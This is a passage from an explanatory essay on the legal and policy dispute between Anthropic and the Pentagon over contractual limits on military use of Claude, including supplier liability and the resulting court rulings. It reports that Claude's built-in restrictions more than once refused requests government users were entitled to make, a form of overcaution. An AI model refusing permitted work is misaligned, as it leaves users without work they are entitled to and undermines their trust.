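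Suppliers are harder to hold responsible. The laws of war mainly govern states and the people who fight for them, and a software company does not usually decide whether to attack. In American courts, military contractors also have a defence set out by the Supreme Court in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It can protect a supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of.

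If Palantir's contract did not require Maven to detect stale intelligence, the software may have met its specifications even though some staff relied on it to do so. A clear warning about what a product cannot do would help its users, and under *Boyle* it could also protect the supplier. Some suppliers want to go further and forbid uses they consider unsafe.

### May a supplier restrict a commander?

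Anthropic tried to restrict how the Pentagon used its Claude models, which American intelligence and defence agencies had used since 2024. Its terms allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in detail.

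In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

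Calling the two restrictions "veto power" is misleading. The court found that they were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them through technology nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. A commander who broke them would have breached a contract, but the company could not have stopped the attack.

Claude's training may lead it to refuse a request even when the contract allows it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the federal appeals court in Washington noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The California court examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model. A refusal in the middle of an operation would worry a commander much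 more than a contract term.

The Pentagon's supporters argue that officials who answer to voters should decide how to fight, within the law. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, objects to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The worry is reasonable, because if five suppliers each wrote their own rules, a commander might need legal advice on contracts as well as on military law. Stanciuc reports that the two sides had already disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation.

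Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Pilots accept a manufacturer's limit on how much weight an aircraft can carry, and few people would say this gives the manufacturer a veto over the air force. Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

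This argument works better for autonomous warfare than for surveillance. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance rested partly on reliability and partly on its view that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do. The latter is a political judgement, and the company has no special authority to make it for the country, although it can decline to sell. A limit that rests on reliability should end when tests show the model is good enough. The two sides could have agreed on the tests and who would run them.

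Neither restriction would obviously have prevented the Minab strike. Claude was part of Maven, which helps people find targets but leaves them to approve each attack, and a ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not normally cover such software. The most public fight over limits on military AI was about weapons that choose their own targets, and it took place while the United States was preparing strikes on Iran in which people would approve the targets.

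The lawsuits address the narrower question of whether the government could punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. Both the California court and Thayer accept that a supplier and the Pentagon can decline to do business with each other. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had gone further and unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon could not trust the company.

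On 25 September, the Washington appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 supply chain law. Stanciuc reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential and had not punished the company for its opinions.

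At a hearing in May, the judges who later formed the majority stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Anthropic made a similar point when it refused to let Claude run lethal weapons. Unpredictability is a good reason to be careful with any model, but it doesn't justify excluding Anthropic while keeping its competitors. The two courts disagreed on whether the Pentagon had good grounds to distrust the company, which is what would justify treating it differently.

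On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can still buy from a supplier that sets no such limits.
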